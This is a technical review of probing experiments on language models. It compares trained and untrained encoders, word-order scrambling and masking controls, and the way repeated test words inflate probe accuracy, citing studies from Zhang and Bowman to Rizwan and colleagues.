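A model's access to context can matter as much as its training. A left-to-right language model trained on 63 million sentences reached 84.9% on supertags, while the untrained encoder, which read in both directions, reached 85.4%. When the probe had only 1% of the labels, however, the trained model led by 76.2% to 60.9%. Some trained encoders that read in both directions also scored below the untrained one. When the probe had all the labels, no encoder trained to reproduce its input beat the untrained encoder on either task.

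### The neighbouring-word test

Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe on the untrained encoder memorised combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. To test this, they trained new probes to predict a nearby word from a single hidden state. In "I read your letter yesterday", such a probe might have to predict "read" from the hidden state at "letter", two positions later. The possible answers were the roughly 1,000 words that occurred between 100 and 1,000 times in the text.

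The untrained encoders did better on this test than every trained one. The first layer was best for immediate neighbours, and the second tended to be better for more distant words. Zhang and Bowman concluded that trained encoders must capture real syntactic features, because they tag more accurately while preserving less of the neighbouring words' identity.

The first part of the argument, about the untrained encoder, is well supported. When the probe had at least 10% of the labels, the encoder's embedding layer scored almost exactly as well as the word-only baseline, as it should if the probe only learns a tag for each word. The first LSTM layer added 13.8 points on supertags. A table that gives each word a single tag cannot produce this gain, so the random LSTM must be supplying information about the context. Because it has learned nothing, it can only pass on information from the input,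 namely the identity of nearby words and some of their order. The gain on parts of speech was only 3.5 points, which makes sense because they depend less on context.

The neighbouring-word test confirms that this information is available to a probe, but not that the tagging probe used it in that form, because the two probes were trained separately. The tagging probe may have relied on something cruder, such as whether the previous word was one of a few very common ones. Finding out what it used would require removing the neighbours' identities from the hidden states and measuring tagging accuracy again.

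The conclusion about trained encoders is less secure. The test excluded words that occurred more than 1,000 times, including the most common function words, such as "the" and "of", which are especially informative about the grammar of their neighbours. A trained encoder might preserve these words well and lose only the rarer ones. It would then do badly on the test and well at tagging without having learned any grammatical categories. Alternatively, it might lose the identity of the preceding noun but retain the fact that it was a noun, which is the explanation Zhang and Bowman had in mind. Their results are compatible with both explanations.

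Later papers also extended the finding to transformers. Acs and colleagues cite Zhang and Bowman as showing that randomly initialised masked language models, such as BERT, rely on word identity, but Zhang and Bowman tested only LSTMs. The claim about a word's own identity probably holds for BERT too, because an untrained BERT changes that identity very little. But the large gain on supertags may not carry over, because it depends on neighbouring words, which contribute much less to an untrained BERT's hidden states.

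### Random layers on top of ELMo's word vectors

In 2019, two groups applied the control to ELMo, a language model that computes word vectors from spelling and passes them through two bidirectional LSTM layers. Both groups kept the trained word vectors and randomised the LSTM layers, so their controls were random-layers models.

*What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) probed ELMo on tasks ranging from labelling parts of speech to deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. The probe received only the vectors of the words it had to label, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come through ELMo. The average F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the probe finds, was 75.4 with ELMo's word vectors and 84.4 with the full model.

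The control replaced ELMo's LSTM weights with random orthonormal matrices, which rotate vectors without changing their length. This model did significantly better than the word vectors alone, but training accounted for over 70% of the full model's 9-point improvement over those vectors. The random layers added less than 3 points.

Tenney and colleagues also measured how much a probe could gain from neighbouring words without any LSTM. Giving the probe the vectors of the words on either side of each target word closed 72% of the gap between the word vectors alone and full ELMo. Using two words on each side closed 79%. The random LSTM closed less of the gap, presumably because it blends the neighbours into one vector, while this probe received them separately.

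The gap between trained and untrained encoders was clearer when the words were far apart. On the task of naming the grammatical relation between two words, such as subject and verb, the accuracy of both the random LSTM and the window probes fell quickly as the distance grew. Full ELMo lost only 7 points between adjacent words and words separated by eight others. This is better evidence of learning than the average scores, because immediate neighbours give little help in identifying relations between distant words.

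Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether the geometry of the hidden states matches the parse tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. Their probe learns a matrix *B* and computes the squared distance between two words' hidden states as

‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖²

Training adjusts *B* so that these distances approximate the number of links between the words in the tree. The predicted tree is the one that connects all the words with the smallest total distance, and the score is the share of its links that are correct.

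| Input to the probe, or baseline | Correct links |
|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors | 26.8% |
| Linking each word to the next | 48.9% |
| Word vectors averaged with weights that halve with each step of distance | 51.7% |
| Random LSTM layer on the word vectors | 59.8% |
| ELMo, first LSTM layer | 77.0% |
| BERT-large, best layer | 82.5% |

A random layer raises the score by 33 points over the word vectors, about two thirds of the gain from ELMo's trained layer. But word order alone explains much of this, since linking each word to the next gets 48.9% of the links right. Over that baseline, the random layer's gain is less than 40% of the trained layer's. When Hewitt and Manning inspected the random layer's trees, they found mostly chains of neighbouring words with simple deviations.

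Their probe is also less able to memorise than an ordinary classifier, because it only applies one linear transformation and measures distances. The 17-point gap between the random and trained layers is therefore good evidence that training ELMo made the tree easier to read from its hidden states. They did not test an untrained BERT, so the comparison with BERT-large lacks a control of the same architecture.

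### Trained models also encode their neighbours

A probe that can tag words by memorising their neighbours in an untrained encoder might do the same in a trained one. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, repeated the neighbouring-word test on trained BERT-base and ELMo. Their probes chose among 8,282 words, including the common ones that Zhang and Bowman had left out. The table gives the accuracy at each model's best layer.

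| Word to predict | BERT-base | ELMo |
|---|---|---|
| The word itself | 84.8% | 85.0% |
| Next word | 62.3% | 43.7% |
| Previous word | 51.2% | 43.9% |
| Two words away | 24.2% | 21.5% |
| Three words away | 14.7% | 12.8% |

Probes on BERT's embedding layer reached only 6% to 12% accuracy for any of the neighbouring words, so the later layers had added most of this information. The next word was easiest to predict from layer 3, where other researchers had found an attention head that focuses on the next token. Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest that BERT may beat ELMo on syntactic probes because it better preserves the exact neighbouring words rather than because it represents syntax better.

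They propose that any claim to have found linguistic structure should first rule out the context-only hypothesis, which holds that the probe uses only the identity of the neighbouring words. In their view, comparing a trained encoder with an untrained one cannot rule it out, because the two encoders differ in more than grammar. The trained encoder may also compress the context better or preserve more useful parts of it, and either would raise the probe's accuracy even if the model did not represent grammar.

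This objection is sound, but the hypothesis is very hard to reject by any method. The words of a sentence and their order largely determine its grammar, so a powerful enough probe with enough labels could infer it from them. Kunz and Kuhlmann accept that probing results can only indicate how easily a probe learns a task from a model's hidden states. On that reading, Zhang and Bowman's results with 1% of the labels are better evidence of what training contributes than their results with all of them.

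Scores from very small training sets can also be misleading. When Kunz and Kuhlmann trained probes to name grammatical relations, BERT's embedding layer scored higher than its sixth layer with up to 1,024 labelled examples, but the sixth layer was clearly better with 4,096. An informal check suggested that the probe first learned easy cases, such as the link between "the" and its noun, where a clean copy of the word is enough. Zhang and Bowman's smallest training set was much larger, with up to 10,000 labelled words at about 20 words per sentence.

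Vector length also affects probe accuracy when labels are few. In another test, Kunz and Kuhlmann joined each of ELMo's word vectors to a copy of itself, which doubles its length without adding information. With small training sets, the doubling raised the word vectors' accuracy from below that of ELMo's first LSTM layer to above it. With all the data, it made almost no difference (72.7% against 72.9%), and the LSTM layer led with 85.7%. Using a single small training set can therefore reverse a ranking. Kunz and Kuhlmann recommend plotting accuracy over a range of training set sizes. Codelength, a measure that Voita and Titov proposed in 2020, condenses such a curve into one number.

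## What happens to an untrained transformer's probe when the word order is scrambled?

Scrambling the word order of a sentence changes a probe's accuracy by less than 1% on an untrained transformer, but lowers it by about 6 points on a trained one. Acs and colleagues found this with two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, and concluded that probes on untrained transformers rely mostly on word identity.

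This is almost certainly correct for a fully random model, though the way such a model is built supports it more than the scrambling result does. It is only partly correct for a random-layers model, because the trained embedding layer contains grammatical information as well as word identity.

### Average scores on the 247 tasks

Acs and colleagues took their sentences from Universal Dependencies, a collection of grammatically annotated texts in more than 100 languages. In each task, the probe predicts the case, gender, number or tense of an adjective, noun, proper noun or verb in one language. Six in ten tasks have two possible labels, while Hungarian noun case has 18. Nearly a third of the tasks are in Slavic languages, where words change form a great deal.

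XLM-RoBERTa has the same number of layers and the same vector length as mBERT, but its vocabulary contains 250,000 subwords instead of 118,000. The table gives the probes' average accuracy. In the third column, the probe uses only the trained model's embedding layer.

| Model | Trained | Trained embedding layer only | Random layers | Fully random | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 90.4% | 80.0% | 73.5% | 67.0% | 41.0% |
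| XLM-RoBERTa | 91.8% | 82.2% | 74.7% | 70.1% | 41.0% |

Acs and colleagues ran the experiments on untrained models once, but averaged their main results over ten runs. The test sets contain 49,400 sentences in total, so the random choice of test sentences should shift an average by only about 0.2 points. A different random seed for the untrained model could shift it further, and measuring that effect would take more than one run.

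### Masking and shuffling

Both models have a mask token, a special vocabulary entry that replaces some words during training so the model learns to guess them. Acs and colleagues used it to hide words from the probe. They masked the two words before the target, the two words after it, two words on each side, or the target itself. In a fifth version, they shuffled the words in the sentence.

They made each change in both the training and the test sentences and trained a new probe each time. Because the probe could adapt to scrambled sentences, a drop in accuracy means that the hidden states contain less usable information. Some of that loss may occur because a trained model saw almost no scrambled text in training and handles it badly.

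The table shows results for the trained models and for the letter-by-letter network, which learns only from each task's 2,000 training sentences.

| Change to the sentence | mBERT | XLM-RoBERTa | Letter-by-letter network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 91.8% | 85.0% |
| Two words before the target masked | 88.4% | 90.3% | 84.2% |
| Two words after the target masked | 89.1% | 90.9% | 85.1% |
| Two words on each side masked | 86.0% | 87.9% | 83.8% |
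| Words shuffled | 84.6% | 86.1% | 83.4% |
| Target word masked | 75.8% | 80.0% | 60.2% |

Shuffling lowers probe accuracy on the trained models only slightly more than masking the four nearest words does, and the two effects are highly correlated across tasks. Most of the drop from shuffling therefore probably comes from separating the target word from its immediate neighbours, such as an article or a preposition.

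Acs and colleagues repeated the shuffling and the three kinds of neighbour masking on the untrained models. Each changed the average accuracy by less than 1% in both the fully random and the random-layers models.

The arithmetic for BERT-base predicts a very small effect. MBERT has the same layer design, and its tokenizer splits the sentences in these tasks into 38 subwords on average. At that length, the formula for random attention predicts that after 12 layers, the sentence average's contribution has only about 5% of the variance of the word's own part, about half the figure for 20 tokens. Shuffling leaves this contribution almost unchanged, while masking four words changes a few of the vectors in the average.

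It is less clear whether the experiment also tested the probes' use of word position. Acs and colleagues write that the target word stays fixed while the rest of the sentence moves, but in their example the target "read" moves from ninth place to third. If targets also moved in the experiments, shuffling would have broken any link between position and label, so the probes on untrained models must make little use of position. If targets stayed in place, their position vectors never changed, and the probes may have used them.

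### Do random layers match the embedding layer?

Acs and colleagues give two arguments for their conclusion. First, they infer from the shuffling result that word identity matters most and word order hardly at all. Second, a probe on an untrained model is as accurate as a probe on that model's embedding layer, which would mean that the random layers add nothing to what the embeddings provide. They therefore decided against using untrained models as baselines.

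Acs and colleagues' own figures contradict their claim about the embedding layer. Hamerlik, one of the co-authors, later limited the claim to random-layers models in *Indirect Probing Experiments* (2024). But a random-layers model has the same embedding layer as the trained model, and a probe on that layer reaches 80.0% for mBERT and 82.2% for XLM-RoBERTa. Adding random layers on top lowers these scores by 6.5 and 7.5 points. The claim might still hold for fully random models, but Acs and colleagues report no separate score for a random embedding layer.

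The way the probe combines layers may explain the gap. The probe takes a weighted sum of 13 layers and could put nearly all the weight on the embedding layer, but on the trained models the weights stayed close to equal. In mBERT, the largest weight was at most 2.22 times the smallest in any task. If the weights were also close to equal on the random-layers models, about a thirteenth of the total was on the unaltered embeddings and the rest was on vectors that random layers had altered. Those alterations differ from word to word, so they could make the vectors of grammatically similar words less alike, which would hurt a probe that has to generalise to new words.

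The gap doesn't undermine the main idea, since random layers that lower accuracy are clearly not supplying useful information about the sentence. But it does affect the estimate of how much training the later layers adds. Subtracting the random-layers model's score gives 16.9 points for mBERT and 17.1 for XLM-RoBERTa, while subtracting the trained embedding layer's score gives only 10.4 and 9.6. The embedding layer is therefore the stricter baseline for these tasks, and it requires no random weights.

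### The shortcut is probably the word's ending

Memorising whole words cannot explain the untrained models' scores. A task's 2,000 training sentences contain 1,644 different target words on average and its 200 test sentences contain 190, with no overlap between the two sets. Yet a probe on a fully random model beats the majority baseline by 26 points with mBERT and 29 with XLM-RoBERTa. If every target were a single subword, the probe would have almost no information about new words and should score near that baseline.

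The most likely explanation is that different words share subwords, especially endings. Acs and colleagues mention only word identity, so this is an inference from their set-up, but several details support it. mBERT's tokenizer splits the target words into 3.1 subwords on average, compared with 1.9 for all words in the dataset. The probe reads the vector of only one subword. For each task, Acs and colleagues tried the target's first and last subwords and kept whichever did better on the tuning data. In 98% of the tasks, that was the last subword.

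For example, the Hungarian case ending "-nál" means "at", so "háznál" is "at the house" and "asztalnál" is "at the table". If the tokenizer separates the ending in both words, the probe could learn from "háznál" that the random vector for "nál" goes with this case. It could then label "asztalnál" correctly even if that word was not in its training data. Nouns in the nominative, the form used for subjects, have no case ending, so their last subwords vary much more and the method should work less well.

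Suppose the probe is right on 90% of the test words whose last subword occurred as an ending in its training data, and on 41% of the others. Roughly 53% of the test words would then need a familiar ending for the probe to reach the fully random mBERT's 67.0%, and roughly 59% for it to reach XLM-RoBERTa's 70.1%. Counting the shared endings in the dataset and scoring the two groups of words separately would test these estimates.

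The difference between the two fully random models also suggests that subwords affect probe accuracy. XLM-RoBERTa leads by 3.1 points, although neither model has learned anything in its layers or embeddings. The most obvious difference between them is XLM-RoBERTa's tokenizer, which has about twice as many subwords and splits the target words into fewer pieces, 2.6 on average. Acs and colleagues argue that XLM-RoBERTa has both a better vocabulary and better embeddings for these tasks. But its lead shrinks to 1.2 points when both models keep their trained embeddings, so much of the advantage on untrained models probably comes from the vocabulary. With only one run per model, the random seeds could account for part of the difference.

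Even a model with fully random weights uses a tokenizer whose vocabulary was learned from real text. An algorithm built that vocabulary by counting strings of characters, and frequent strings often coincide with grammatical endings, which helps the probe on the untrained model. Subtracting the untrained score therefore also subtracts the tokenizer's contribution, which is appropriate if the aim is to measure what the model's weights have learned.

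The word-ending explanation also fits the scrambling result. In the example of Acs and colleagues, shuffling moves whole words, so each ending stays attached to its word. Masking the neighbouring words also leaves the ending intact. Neither change should have much effect on a probe that relies on endings.

### Is a probe that ignores word order relying on word identity?

A probe can be unaffected by word order and still draw on real grammatical knowledge. FastText gives a word the same vector whatever sentence it appears in, so shuffling cannot affect it. But related forms have similar vectors, and a probe on them averages 83.3% on these tasks, well above any of the untrained transformers.

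The letter-by-letter network is an even better comparison because it does read the sentence in order. Shuffling lowers its accuracy by only 1.6 points. The grammar it has learned from the labelled examples is mostly the grammar of word forms, which barely requires context. In the full treebanks for the 42 languages, only 6.5% of words have more than one possible analysis for the four properties in the tasks. On such data, a small effect of shuffling shows that a system makes little use of context, but not whether it has memorised endings or learned something more general about them.

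A fully random model's vectors contain no grammar by construction, so the probe can only predict labels from the identity of subwords, their positions, or some mixture of the two. The shuffling result shows that subword order contributes very little to the probe's accuracy.

The same argument does not work for a random-layers model, because its trained embeddings can help the probe with endings it has not seen. This presumably explains most of the random-layers mBERT's 6.5-point lead over the fully random one. A probe on this model may ignore word order completely and still use information that mBERT learned. Saying that the probe relies on word identity would therefore be misleading if "word identity" means identity regardless of grammar.

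Shuffling also does not show whether the probe uses other words in the sentence. In "I read your letter yesterday", only "yesterday" indicates that "read" is in the past tense. That word is still in the sentence after shuffling, and also after the two words following "read" are masked, because those are "your" and "letter". A probe that had learned to detect "yesterday" anywhere in the sentence would therefore stay accurate in both tests. This is unlikely in an untrained BERT, where a single distant word contributes a tiny part of the vector, but the experiments do not rule it out.

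### Averages can hide the tasks where context matters

The effect of shuffling on the trained models varies widely between tasks. It is close to zero for verbs, whose forms usually show their tense and number, and for the Uralic languages, such as Finnish and Hungarian, which mark case with endings. It is largest for the two Indic languages, Hindi and Urdu.

To find out where in the sentence the information lies, Acs and colleagues calculated Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. They divided each sentence into nine positions relative to the target, masked every possible combination of them and trained a probe for each, which took 512 experiments per task and model. The Shapley value of position *i* is

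φ(*i*) = (1/*n*) × Σ [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)] / C(*n*−1, |*S*|)

where *n* is 9 and the sum runs over all sets *S* of other positions. Here *v*(*S*) is the probe's accuracy when only the positions in *S* are visible, rescaled to 0 with everything masked and 100 with nothing masked. The Shapley value is thus the average gain from making a position visible. The nine values add up to 100.

On average across all tasks, the target word accounts for 58.9 of the 100 points with mBERT and 79.0 with the letter-by-letter network. But for predicting the grammatical case of Hindi and Urdu nouns and proper nouns, about two thirds of the total comes from the next word and little from the noun itself. In these languages, a noun takes the oblique case only when a postposition (like a preposition, but placed after the noun) follows it.

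Acs and colleagues report the untrained models' scores only as averages over all 247 tasks, five of which concern case in Hindi and Urdu. Even if shuffling had lowered an untrained model's accuracy by 20 points on all five, its overall average would have fallen by only 0.4 points. More likely, the untrained models already did poorly on these tasks, so shuffling could not lower their accuracy much. Scores for each task would show which is true. They would also test the ending explanation, which predicts that untrained models do well on Finnish and Hungarian case and badly on Hindi and Urdu case.

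Acs and colleagues also found that the words before the target contribute more than those after it. For mBERT, the totals are 24.3 and 16.7 points. The untrained models show no such asymmetry, which Acs and colleagues take as a sign that it comes from language and not from the architecture. That inference is reasonable, but the lack of asymmetry is not additional evidence for word identity, because if masking neighbours on either side has almost no effect, the two sides can't differ noticeably.

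### Masking the target would be a more direct test

The published comparison for untrained models includes shuffling and neighbour masking but omits target masking, which would test the word-identity explanation most directly. If a probe on an untrained model relies on the target's subwords, masking the target should reduce the probe's accuracy to nearly the majority baseline of 41.0%. Any accuracy clearly above that would have to come from the rest of the sentence or the target's position.

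The letter-by-letter network still reaches 60.2% with the target masked, so a small network can learn that much about the context from 2,000 sentences. If an untrained transformer scored close to 60% in the same test, its random layers would be passing on much more of the context than the arithmetic implies. Conversely, masking everything except the target should leave the fully random mBERT near 67%.

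When the target word is masked, trained mBERT still gets 75.8% of the labels right, compared with 73.5% for the random-layers mBERT when the target is visible. For XLM-RoBERTa, the figures are 80.0% and 74.7%. The trained models can evidently infer a good deal about a missing word's grammar from its surroundings, which is close to what their training required. The target's identity cannot explain the trained models' scores, but the probe could still be using the identity of neighbouring words, as Kunz and Kuhlmann's context-only hypothesis proposes.

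Hamerlik describes a more selective version of this test on trained models, which masks the target together with a word grammatically linked to it. Masking the subject as well as the target lowered accuracy by 10.46% compared with masking the target alone, and by 15% when the target was a verb. Masking an adjective that modifies the target lowered it by about 6%. Masking random words had the smallest effect of the changes Hamerlik compared.

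These results fit the rules of agreement, in which a verb matches its subject and an adjective matches its noun. They are more informative than shuffling because they show which words the probe depends on. They do not establish that the model represents the agreement rule, since a subject's ending may predict the verb's label directly. Repeating the test on an untrained model would help, because its near-uniform random attention gives a subject no more weight than any other word. Any special effect of subjects there would have to come from what the probe learned from the labels.

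### Models trained on scrambled text

The experiments so far scramble the sentences that a finished model reads. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) instead scrambled the training text. They shuffled every sentence in a collection of books and Wikipedia articles so that no word kept its place, then trained RoBERTa, a 12-layer English relative of BERT, on the result. A model trained this way can learn which words tend to occur together, but hardly anything about their normal order.

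They compared it with four other versions of RoBERTa. One was trained on the original text. Another was trained on words drawn at random according to their frequency, which removes information about which words occur together. A third was trained on normal text without position vectors, so it had no information about word order. The last was untrained. They then fine-tuned each version by training all of its weights further on a labelled task, with the sentences in normal order.

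The table gives accuracies on three of the tasks: judging a review's sentiment, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and recognising paraphrases. The paraphrase task uses sentence pairs that share most of their words, so the answer often depends on word order.

| Training before fine-tuning | Sentiment | Inference | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 93.8% | 86.1% | 94.5% |
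| Shuffled sentences | 90.4% | 82.6% | 89.7% |
| Randomly drawn words | 83.2% | 71.9% | 58.6% |
| Normal text, no position vectors | 83.2% | 63.4% | 57.2% |
| None | 82.0% | 65.7% | 56.6% |

Across all tasks scored by accuracy, shuffling the training text lowered scores by an average of 3.3 points, while drawing the words at random lowered them by 18. Most of the benefit of training on normal text therefore came from learning which words occur in the same sentences. Sinha and colleagues call this distributional information.

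If scrambling a sentence has little effect on a probe, the probe may still be using more than word identity. The model trained on shuffled sentences learned much more than how to tell words apart, even though natural word order played almost no part in its training. An untrained model's random weights rule out such learned knowledge, but the scrambling test alone would not.

Sinha and colleagues also probed their models for syntax. With trained probes, the models that had learned from scrambled text did surprisingly well, in some cases almost as well as the normal model. But they did worse on tasks that depend on syntax when tested directly on their own predictions, without a trained classifier. The trained probes had largely missed this deficit, perhaps because they could learn enough from their labels to make up for it.

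An untrained baseline would not reveal this problem. The model trained on shuffled sentences might beat an untrained copy by a wide margin on a syntactic probe because it had learned something, which a researcher could easily mistake for knowledge of sentence structure. Comparing a normal model with one trained on shuffled text comes closer to isolating what the normal model learned from word order. However, each shuffled-text model took up to three days to train on 64 graphics processors, whereas creating an untrained copy takes almost no computation. Sinha and colleagues have released their models, so researchers who study RoBERTa can use them without repeating the training.

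Even these models have some information about order. Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words, so the subwords of a split word presumably stayed together and in sequence. The model could learn from them that neighbouring positions are related. Position vectors matter, because the version without them scored 57.2% on paraphrases, against 89.7% for the version trained on shuffled sentences. But the version without position vectors also lacked them during fine-tuning, when the other models could learn about normal word order, so the difference could come from either pre-training or fine-tuning. Shuffling subwords before training would be a stricter control, but it would also break up many of the words.

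## How do words repeated between training and test data inflate probe accuracy?

If most test words also occur in the training data with the same label, a probe can score well by memorising each word's label. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, removed such items from a part-of-speech test set. Accuracy fell from 66% to 25% on an untrained BERT, but only from 97% to 83% on the trained one.

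Trained models encode word identity too, especially in their first layers, so repeated words can raise both scores.

### A worked example

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 words. In the training data, 860 of them occur with only one label, 100 with several, and 40 not at all. A pure memoriser, like the word-only baseline, gives each word its most frequent training label. The table compares this memoriser with a probe that uses each word's context. The numbers are invented.

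| Test words | Number | Memoriser, correct | Context probe, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen with one label | 860 | 860 | 850 |
| Seen with several labels | 100 | 60 | 90 |
| Unseen | 40 | 5 | 32 |
| All words | 1,000 | 92.5% | 97.2% |
| Ambiguous and unseen words only | 140 | 46.4% | 87.1% |

On the full test set, the memoriser is only 4.7 points behind. On the 140 words where memorising is not enough, it is 40.7 points behind. If *s* is the share of words seen with one label, the overall gap is

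*s* × (gap on those words) + (1 − *s*) × (gap on the rest)

which here is 0.86 × (−1.2) + 0.14 × 40.7. The large gap counts for only 14% of the total, so a small difference between a trained and an untrained model can hide a large difference on the words that require context.

### How common are memorisable items?

Ray Choudhury and Kalra looked for this problem in 17 datasets for edge probing, a family of tests in which the probe labels a span of words or a pair of spans. Tenney and colleagues had used many of the same datasets. For each one, Ray Choudhury and Kalra estimated how many test items three heuristics could solve without a language model:

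- Exact memorisation solves an item if the same span occurs in the training data with a single label.
- Frequency memorisation guesses from how often the span had each label in training.
- Uniform memorisation, included as a baseline, gives each label the same chance.

By their count, exact memorisation solves 97.1% of the part-of-speech items in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of annotated newspaper text, and 89.9% of the items in CoNLL chunking, where the task is to label simple phrases. It solves only 3.4% of the items in SemEval relation classification, which asks how two nouns in a sentence are related. That figure is much lower because the same pair of nouns seldom occurs twice, while single words recur often.

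The 97.1% figure cannot be right under the stated definition. Ambiguous words make up over half of running English text, so fewer than half of the test items can be words with a single training label. The figure more likely counts all items that occur in training, or those that occur there with the same label, even if they also have other labels. The results for the other two heuristics are also hard to interpret. Guessing by frequency should do at least as well as guessing uniformly, but its reported accuracy on the Penn Treebank is 42.0%, compared with 52.6% for uniform guessing.

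If the filter removes every test item that occurred in training with the same label, the remaining words are either new or have a label they never had in training. A memoriser gets every word in the second group wrong. This makes the filtered test harder for a memoriser than the 140 words in the example above, which include ambiguous words with familiar labels.

### What happens when these items are removed?

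Ray Choudhury and Kalra trained probes on the top layer of BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, and on fully random copies of both. They compared accuracy on the full test sets with accuracy on the items that exact memorisation could not solve. The table shows results for BERT with a linear probe. The scores on all items are calculated from the reported drops and the scores on the remaining items.

| Task | Memorisable items | Trained, all items | Untrained, all items | Trained, remaining | Untrained, remaining |
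|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech (Penn Treebank) | 97.1% | 96.8% | 66.0% | 83.3% | 24.8% |
| Phrase types (CoNLL chunking) | 89.9% | 92.6% | 67.5% | 81.4% | 50.3% |
| Names (CoNLL 2003) | 86.9% | 96.8% | 82.8% | 88.0% | 54.3% |
| Type of grammatical link (Penn Treebank) | 62.2% | 86.6% | 52.6% | 78.6% | 33.6% |
| Whether a link exists (Penn Treebank) | 68.0% | 68.9% | 66.3% | 64.5% | 63.1% |
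| Relation between nouns (SemEval) | 3.4% | 56.2% | 22.6% | 55.1% | 22.4% |

Accuracy fell more on the untrained models than on the trained ones in 11 of the 17 datasets, and more than twice as much in eight of those. It changed little in four of the other six, partly because those four datasets contain fewer memorisable items.

These drops are percentages of the original accuracy, so the same drop in points looks larger for a model that starts lower. On CoNLL chunking, the untrained BERT lost 25.5% of its accuracy (17 points) and the trained one lost 12.0% (11 points). On labelling larger phrases, the untrained BERT lost 17.4% and the trained one 13.3%, but the trained model lost slightly more in points (9.6 against 8.1). For part-of-speech tagging, the difference is large by either measure.

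Some of the trained models' drop in accuracy probably isn't due to memorising, because the remaining items include many rare words, which are harder for any system. The result shows that the untrained models depend much more on repetition, but it doesn't measure exactly how much the trained models depend on it.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra argue that repeated items largely explain why earlier studies found similar accuracy with trained and untrained models. Their results support this only in part, because the trained BERT already led the untrained one by 31 points on Penn Treebank tagging before they removed repeated items. Removing them widened the lead to 59 points. When the probe had a hidden layer, the lead grew from 14 points to 35.

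The untrained BERT was also an unusually weak baseline in these experiments. Its 66.0% accuracy on parts of speech is well below the 89.9% that Zhang and Bowman's word-only baseline reached on newspaper text. Even with a hidden layer, the probe reached only 82.9%, so it had not fully learned the labels of the words in its training data. This is likely because the probe used only the top layer, where 12 random layers have altered each word's vector, and because it was trained for only three passes over the data.

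The initial weights may also have contributed. Ray Choudhury and Kalra cite an initialization scheme that, for BERT's vector length, would make the attention weights nearly twice as large as BERT's defaults. If they used it, averaging over the sentence would obscure much of each word's identity by the top layer.

### Exceptions

On the task of deciding whether two words are grammatically linked, filtering produced little difference in accuracy between trained and untrained models. With a linear probe, the untrained RoBERTa scored slightly higher than the trained one on the remaining Penn Treebank items, 64.2% against 63.9%. This is probably because the probe receives the average of the two words' vectors. A linear function of an average is the average of the function's values for each word, so the probe scores the words separately and cannot check whether they belong together. Adding a hidden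 layer to the probe raised accuracy to 86.7% on the trained BERT and 80.1% on the untrained one.

On a dataset of difficult pronouns, the linear probe scored 48.4% with BERT and 49.7% with the untrained copy. Both scores are about chance for a yes-or-no question, so the dataset gave no useful comparison.

In a larger dataset, where the probe decides whether two phrases refer to the same thing, removing memorisable items raised the linear probe's accuracy. The answer is "no" for 78.3% of the test pairs in that dataset, so a probe can do well by nearly always predicting "no". When Ray Choudhury and Kalra balanced the two answers, accuracy fell as expected, and it fell further on the untrained models.

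The SemEval task, by contrast, has almost no repeated items, so repetition cannot be hiding what the model learned. The trained BERT led by about 33 points both before and after filtering. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that, on large datasets, filtering may remove the need to replace accuracy with codelength.

### Trained models offer the same shortcut

A probe on a trained model can also memorise words if the hidden states reveal which word is at each position. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, measured this in 25 models, from BERT-base to models with 8 billion parameters, using text in six languages. At every layer, they trained one probe to identify a word's base form ("walk" for "walked") and another to identify its inflection, such as past tense or plural.

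In English, linear probes identified a word's base form with 80% to 100% accuracy in the first layers, and accuracy fell with depth. The decline was steepest in models like BERT and more gradual in GPT-style models. Averaged over models, accuracy in Turkish fell from 95% to 25%, while in Russian and Chinese it was still 60% to 80% in the later layers. Accuracy on inflection hardly changed with depth, staying at around 90% to 100% in English and 80% to 90% in Turkish.

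Li and Subramani also trained the probes on random labels for each word. In the base-form test, the probes learned the random labels about as well as the real ones. Li and Subramani take this as a sign that surface correlations drive the high accuracy in the first layers. But a word's base form is itself close to an arbitrary label, since a probe can learn that "went" belongs to "go" just by recognising "went". The result still shows that the early layers of trained models let a probe memorise almost any labelling of this kind.

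For inflection, accuracy was 40 to 60 points higher on real labels than on random ones, so the probe's ability to memorise random labels cannot explain most of the score. Repeated words may still contribute to it.

The location of the information fits the explanation for untrained models. In the middle layers, probes identified the base form in about 20% to 40% of cases from the attention output alone, and in 60% to 90% from the full hidden states, which include the copy carried upward by the residual connections.

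Training can reduce how much information about word identity a model's representations contain. Li and Subramani probed checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B from different points in training. Probes for a word's base form were most accurate on the earlier checkpoints, and their accuracy tended to fall as training continued. Probes for inflection already did well on the earliest checkpoints. Subtracting an untrained model's score is therefore more likely to remove too much in the later layers.

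### Word identity can return in later layers

In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found a less regular pattern in newer models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. They trained a probe to identify the exact input token from its hidden state. Accuracy was high in the first layers and lowest about 40% to 60% of the way through the model, then partly recovered before falling again near the final layers.

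The two papers measured different things. A model can keep "walk" and "walked" close together and still make it hard to tell which was in the input. Rizwan and colleagues also used a more restricted probe, which transforms the hidden state linearly and compares the result with the model's own embedding layer instead of learning separate weights for every token. Low accuracy in the middle layers may mean that the token's identity is in a form this probe cannot use.

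Memorised words can therefore contribute more to a probe's accuracy at a layer than the layer's depth suggests. When later layers predict a property well, researchers should measure how well those layers also predict word identity instead of assuming that the model has discarded it.

Rizwan and colleagues also tested how strongly shared words affect similarity. They compared a sentence with a paraphrase and with a sentence that used nearly the same words but meant something different. For example, they changed the open pizza boxes in a caption to closed ones. A model passed if the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the altered sentence.

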